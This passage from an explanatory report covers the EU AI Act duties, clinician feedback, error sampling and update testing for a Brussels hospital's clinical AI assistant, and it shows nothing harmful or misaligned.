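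Article 13 requires instructions for users that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A good audit record can supply most of this information. But the right applies only when the AI system's use is listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Annex III includes triage of emergency patients but not ordinary advice about antibiotics, so the woman with the bladder infection probably could not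 use this right.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates for the high-risk rules, which are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* puts medical devices in the later group. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. However, the rules defining high-risk systems are postponed, so the Article 86 right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

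The Brussels hospital notified the Belgian regulator of its assistant as an in-house medical device. In-house devices don't need the outside assessment that normally makes a medical device high-risk under the Act, so these duties may not apply to the assistant. The hospital followed them anyway, with version control, technical documentation and user training.

### Feedback that dried up in routine use

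The same hospital gave clinicians an easy way to report bad answers. They could rate a reply, pick a reason and add a comment, and the project team reviewed the reports every month. In the one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. After the launch across the hospital, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations from May to October 2025 and left 190 ratings, on less than 1% of replies. Griot and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher in the pilot because the volunteers were unusually keen and knew that the team was watching.

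Of those 190 ratings, 100 were negative, but that count is a poor measure of how often the assistant was wrong. If one reply in a hundred was dangerously wrong, there would be about 200 such replies, and the team would receive ratings on only about two of them if clinicians rated them no more often than the rest. Clinicians are probably more likely to rate a reply when they notice an error, but they can't report errors they miss. The ratings are also unreliable. In the pilot, one physician gave a reply a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on.

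Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to sample conversations systematically or have a second model look for unsafe answers. Sampling is practical at this scale. Reviewing 13 conversations a week would have covered about 300 over the five months. If reviewers found no dangerous errors in those 300, a true rate above 1% would be unlikely. But only 11% of conversations asked for clinical decision support, so a random 300 would include about 33 of them. The hospital should sample those separately and more heavily. Reviewers need the stored inputs as well as the replies to tell whether the model invented a fact or repeated it from an old note.

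A second model can read every conversation, but it may miss the same errors as the assistant, so people should also check some of the conversations it passes. What clinicians edit and what they finally do also provide feedback, without anyone having to volunteer a rating. If doctors suddenly start rejecting the assistant's antibiotic advice, someone should find out why. Steady acceptance doesn't necessarily show that the advice is good, because doctors may have stopped checking it.

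### Testing again after an update

Before changing a model, the Brussels team tests the new version on MedQA's exam questions and on its own standard tasks. Selected physicians then use it in their work for a fixed period, and the team releases or rejects it based on their feedback. MedQA is a weak test of this assistant because 63% of its conversations were about finding or summarising information, and the exam doesn't require searching a chart. The physicians' trial is closer to real use but too small to reveal rare errors.

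Audit records allow a better test of a model update. With patients' data protected, the hospital can run a few hundred stored cases through the old and new versions, several times each, and have clinicians compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The total score isn't enough, because it doesn't show which cases changed. If the old version handled 285 of 300 cases acceptably and the new one handles 288, the update may have fixed ten cases and broken seven. In one of those seven, the new version might omit a warning about warfarin that the old version reliably gave.

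The same test is worth running when staff change the system prompt, the document collection or the length limit, since any of these can alter an answer even if the model stays the same. For a rented model, the contract should require notice of each update and access to both versions for long enough to compare them.
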